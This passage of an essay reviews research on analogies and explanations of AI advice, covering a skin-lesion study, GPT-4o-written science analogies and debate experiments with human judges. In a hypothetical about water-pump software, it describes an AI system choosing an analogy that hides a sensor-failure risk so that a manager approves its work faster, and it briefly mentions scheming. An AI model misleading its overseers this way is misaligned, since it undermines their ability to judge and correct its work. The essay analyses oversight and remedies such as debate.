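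Five experts rated about half of the 600 analogies and judged roughly a third of them factually incorrect. The experts rarely agreed about quality. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is no better than chance, their agreement on whether an analogy was helpful was 0.14. One analogy was that lemon is seldom found in high-calorie food, much as hair is irrelevant for recognising a human. Two experts gave it the highest mark for helpfulness and two gave it the lowest. The researchers ended up with 37 analogies that were correct and easy to understand.

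In the main experiment, 280 people judged whether skin lesions in 14 photographs were malignant. The AI system was correct on ten of them. Its explanations referred to visible signs, such as streaks or dots. A brief version listed the signs and rated each as strong or moderate evidence, while a fuller version stated what each sign suggested. Some people also got an analogy after the fuller version, either automatically or by clicking a button.

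| | Advice only | Brief explanation | Fuller explanation | Fuller, with analogy | Fuller, analogy on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55 | 55 | 55 | 53 | 62 |
| Final answers right | 63% | 64% | 65% | 62% | 63% |
| Corrected a wrong answer after right advice | 53% | 49% | 70% | 54% | 58% |
| Kept a right answer after wrong advice | 32% | 48% | 35% | 39% | 43% |

The fuller explanation helped people accept correct advice, but adding an analogy to the same words removed that improvement (70 versus 54 per cent, a statistically significant difference). People who clicked for an analogy scored slightly better than those who got one automatically, but that difference could be due to chance. The analogies also did not help people remember which signs pointed to cancer.

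He and colleagues warn that the fuller explanation without an analogy may have caused over-reliance, because people who read it kept only 35 per cent of their right answers after receiving wrong advice. The evidence for this is weak, because the differences between groups on this measure were not significant and people who got no explanation kept even fewer. Over-reliance was common in every group. For one malignant lesion that the system called benign, 53 per cent of participants were right at first, but only 30 per cent were still right after seeing the advice.

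Of the people who were shown an analogy automatically, a quarter found the analogies helpful, compared with half of those who could ask for one. Many said they couldn't connect the comparison with the medical question. One complained that "it was essentially saying water is wet". Their reactions are understandable, because the researchers had picked each analogy at random from those that fitted the same template, and its writer had been thinking about food or furniture.

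The template could also mislead. One explanation was that a certain type of streak is definitely a sign of malignancy, so its absence helps to predict a benign lesion, just as a beak is definitely a sign of a bird. The analogy fails because every bird has a beak, but many malignant lesions have no streaks. "Definitely" meant only that the sign weighed heavily in the system's calculation, and on a larger set of photographs the system had misclassified 35 per cent of melanomas, a dangerous skin cancer. A patient who relied on the analogy might be reassured by the absence of streaks when she should have seen a doctor.

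Explaining AI advice with similar past cases works a little like an analogy, because it invites the user to treat the new case the same way. In a study of 274 people, Casolin and colleagues tested such examples alone and combined with explanations that highlighted important features. No explanation improved reliance compared with advice alone. People whose explanations included examples accepted wrong advice more often, although these explanations seemed to make the system's predictions easier to interpret.

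In five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, described by Casolin and colleagues, explanations reduced over-reliance when they were easy enough to understand, and people used them more when a correct answer paid better. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the consequences of a mistake. An analogy is easy to understand, but it also has to make the advice easier to check, and a bird's beak doesn't help anyone check a photograph of a mole.

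### Analogies written by a language model

People wrote the analogies in both Delft projects, but Shao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Scientific Concepts*, asked the language model GPT-4o to write three analogies for each of ten ideas from Chinese high-school physics and biology. Of these 30 analogies, 16 were correct. The researchers then added rules to their instructions to prevent the errors they had found, such as objects that break the laws of physics, but the share of correct analogies stayed at 53 per cent. When they had the model choose the best of its three attempts for each idea, six of the ten choices were correct, compared with about five expected from picking at random.

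Next, 49 students took a test on four ideas they had not yet studied. All had the textbook explanation in front of them, and about half also had the model's analogies. The researchers used two good biology analogies, a more fanciful physics one and a physics one they knew to be wrong. Students with analogies did better on the biology questions but not on the physics questions, and they were more confident about both. Students' confidence was almost unrelated to whether they were right.

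One of the good analogies appears to have misled some students. In an immune response, B cells are among the cells that recognise an invader, and plasma cells release the antibodies that eliminate it. The model's analogy covered the antibodies but left out the recognition. On one question about this, students who had the analogy scored 27 percentage points lower than those who didn't, and some of them answered that plasma cells recognise the invader. With 22 usable tests in each group, the difference is about six students on one question out of 20, so chance could have played a part. But the wrong answers were the ones you would expect from the gap in the analogy.

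The textbook passage, on the same sheet of paper, included the missing step. Two of the four students interviewed from the analogy group said they read the analogy first and did not go back to the textbook if the answer already seemed clear.

The analogies worked better once teachers had edited them. In a second study, two teachers chose among the model's analogies, changed them and used them in lessons for a week, with good results in class and in homework. One teacher advised comparing only part of an idea. Falling dominoes can explain a nuclear chain reaction, but he thought the conversion of mass into energy was too abstract to have an everyday counterpart. A teacher can make that judgment because he already knows the physics, but an overseer would need someone else to edit the analogies.

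GPT-4o is far behind the models of late 2026, which probably make fewer factual mistakes of this kind. Newer projects have focused on rating the analogies. *Teaching Through Analogies* (2026) compares analogies from twelve models, as judged by another AI model and seven graduate students. *ANVIL* (2026) describes a system that writes analogies for lecturers. Experts were generally positive about the analogies, and an AI judge found that many met a basic standard for coverage and consistency.

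Such ratings can screen out analogies that are plainly wrong, but they are less likely to catch one like the immune analogy, which Shao and colleagues had themselves classed as correct and satisfying before the students took the test. It left out a step whose importance became clear only when somebody asked a question that depended on it.

### When the system chooses the comparison

Nobody seems to have run an experiment in which an AI system chooses an analogy to explain its own work and an overseer then approves or rejects that work. The case for expecting problems is therefore based mainly on argument, with some support from related experiments.

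Suppose a water company asks an AI system to write new software for its pumps, and a manager has to approve it. The system explains that the software holds the water pressure steady the way cruise control holds a car's speed. That is accurate, but a driver can see the road and brake, while the people running the pumps may see only what the sensors report. If the manager's decision ought to depend on what happens when a sensor fails, the analogy won't help her, and it may keep her from thinking of the question.

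A human engineer could have offered the same comparison, but he would probably have thought of only one or two, while an AI system can produce hundreds and select one. If it drafted 20, and 15 of them would lead the manager to ask about sensors, a random pick would lead her to ask three times out of four. But if its training has rewarded explanations that people approve of quickly, it may pick one of the other five, because a manager with fewer questions approves sooner. This could happen without anything like a plan to deceive her.

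The system may also know about the difference the analogy hides. A seller who compares heat to water may not know how much heat a house loses through its walls, but the system wrote the pump software and could probably describe exactly what it does when a sensor fails. It might leave this out because the manager wanted a short answer, because it misjudged what she needed to know, or because leaving it out had worked well before. She would read the same sentence about cruise control in each case.

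But this is also the best argument for letting AI systems explain their own work. The manager can ask which difference between the pumps and cruise control is most likely to change her decision. A well-behaved system could answer better than almost any human expert, and in seconds. She shouldn't rely on that answer alone, since it comes from the system she is judging, but asking takes little time, and she can put the same question to an engineer or a different company's model.

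Lack of feedback makes all this worse. The homeowner who bought window seals instead of insulation will see the mistake in the heating bill, but a manager whose pumps run smoothly for three years has learned very little about what they do when a sensor fails, so she can't tell whether the comparison misled her. Some judgments about AI are even harder to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how relevant an experiment is to whether a new AI system is scheming, which roughly means secretly working against the people in charge of it. Experts are likely to disagree about questions like this, so there may be nobody who can tell an overseer that he got it wrong.

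Experiments with one-sided advisers give some support to these worries. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes several in which a single adviser argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. People judged less accurately than when they heard two sides debate. When the advisers were human, many of these errors arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Danry and colleagues, which found that deliberately misleading AI explanations can persuade people more than accurate ones do. None of these experiments tested analogies, but an analogy can also draw attention away from the evidence that matters, and there is no obvious reason it should be less effective than other ways of doing so.

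### Hearing from a second system

One proposed remedy is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Two recent experiments tested debate with non-experts and compared it with a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 Americans judged whether claims about covid were true. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. The AI systems were versions of GPT-4o that had access to sources and answered the judges' questions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. The topics were scientific developments that few people have heard of, and the researchers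 made sure that about half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic.

| Share of right answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Covid claims, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Covid claims, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science claims, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science claims, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Science claims, debate followed by a group vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate helped in both experiments, but a single adviser did not. The improvement looks larger on the science claims, but those judges started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing and finished not far above it. They did best when the researchers combined several judges' answers, giving more weight to the confident ones. Group discussion after the debate brought no further improvement, unlike the ten-minute conversations about carbon dioxide that Xie and colleagues tested.

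The single adviser's average result understates its influence. Rahman and colleagues found that only 49 per cent of judges who started with the right answer still held it after the adviser argued for the wrong one. When the judge was wrong and the adviser was right, 75 per cent changed to the right answer, so judges could tell good advice from bad to some extent. Among judges with mainstream views, a right answer turned into a wrong one in 23 per cent of sessions with a single adviser, compared with 9 per cent of debates.

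Debate may also make people's confidence a better guide to whether they are right. Carro and colleagues found that 61 per cent of all judgments after a debate were correct, compared with 75 per cent of the most confident judgments, which were a little over a quarter of the total. The students who read GPT-4o's analogies had no similar reason to trust their confidence.

Neither experiment shows whether a rebuttal exposes a misleading comparison. Rahman and colleagues sorted the arguments by type. The most common type, presenting conflicting evidence, appeared in about two-thirds of debates. Stories were rare, and analogy was not among the types they named. The closest evidence comes from the mock trial about asbestos, where the critique seemed to make jurors reject a sound risk estimate along with a bad argument.

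That result suggests a problem with relying on rebuttals. An opponent can always find some difference to point out, whether or not the comparison was fair. If a second AI system tells the manager only that pumps are not cars, the statement is true but doesn't help her judge the advice. The system has to explain that a failed sensor would leave the pumps running at full pressure, and she then has to decide whether that is correct and whether it matters. Judge Chhabria's reply to the comparison with schoolchildren was useful because he also explained which authors would lose readers and why.

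People might have a cheaper AI model do the judging instead, but Carro and colleagues found that this often fails. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 per cent, which could be due to chance, and none of the three small open models they tested improved.

A simpler approach is to show people the evidence without trying to persuade them. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Google DeepMind gave people an AI assistant for checking facts. People relied on it too much when it showed its explanation, confidence and verdict, but their trust was more appropriate when it showed only search results and evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), however, found that explanations that quoted the relevant evidence and showed how it bore on the verdict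 did not lead people to accept more wrong advice than no explanation did. The paper suggests that quotations help people notice when something doesn't fit, but warns that stronger models may write misleading explanations that are more persuasive.

The two findings are compatible if an explanation helps by giving the reader something to check. A quotation from a source does this, but an analogy doesn't, because its familiar details are about something else. Studying cruise control more closely won't teach the manager anything new about her pumps. She would learn more from a record of what the pumps did when an engineer unplugged a sensor.
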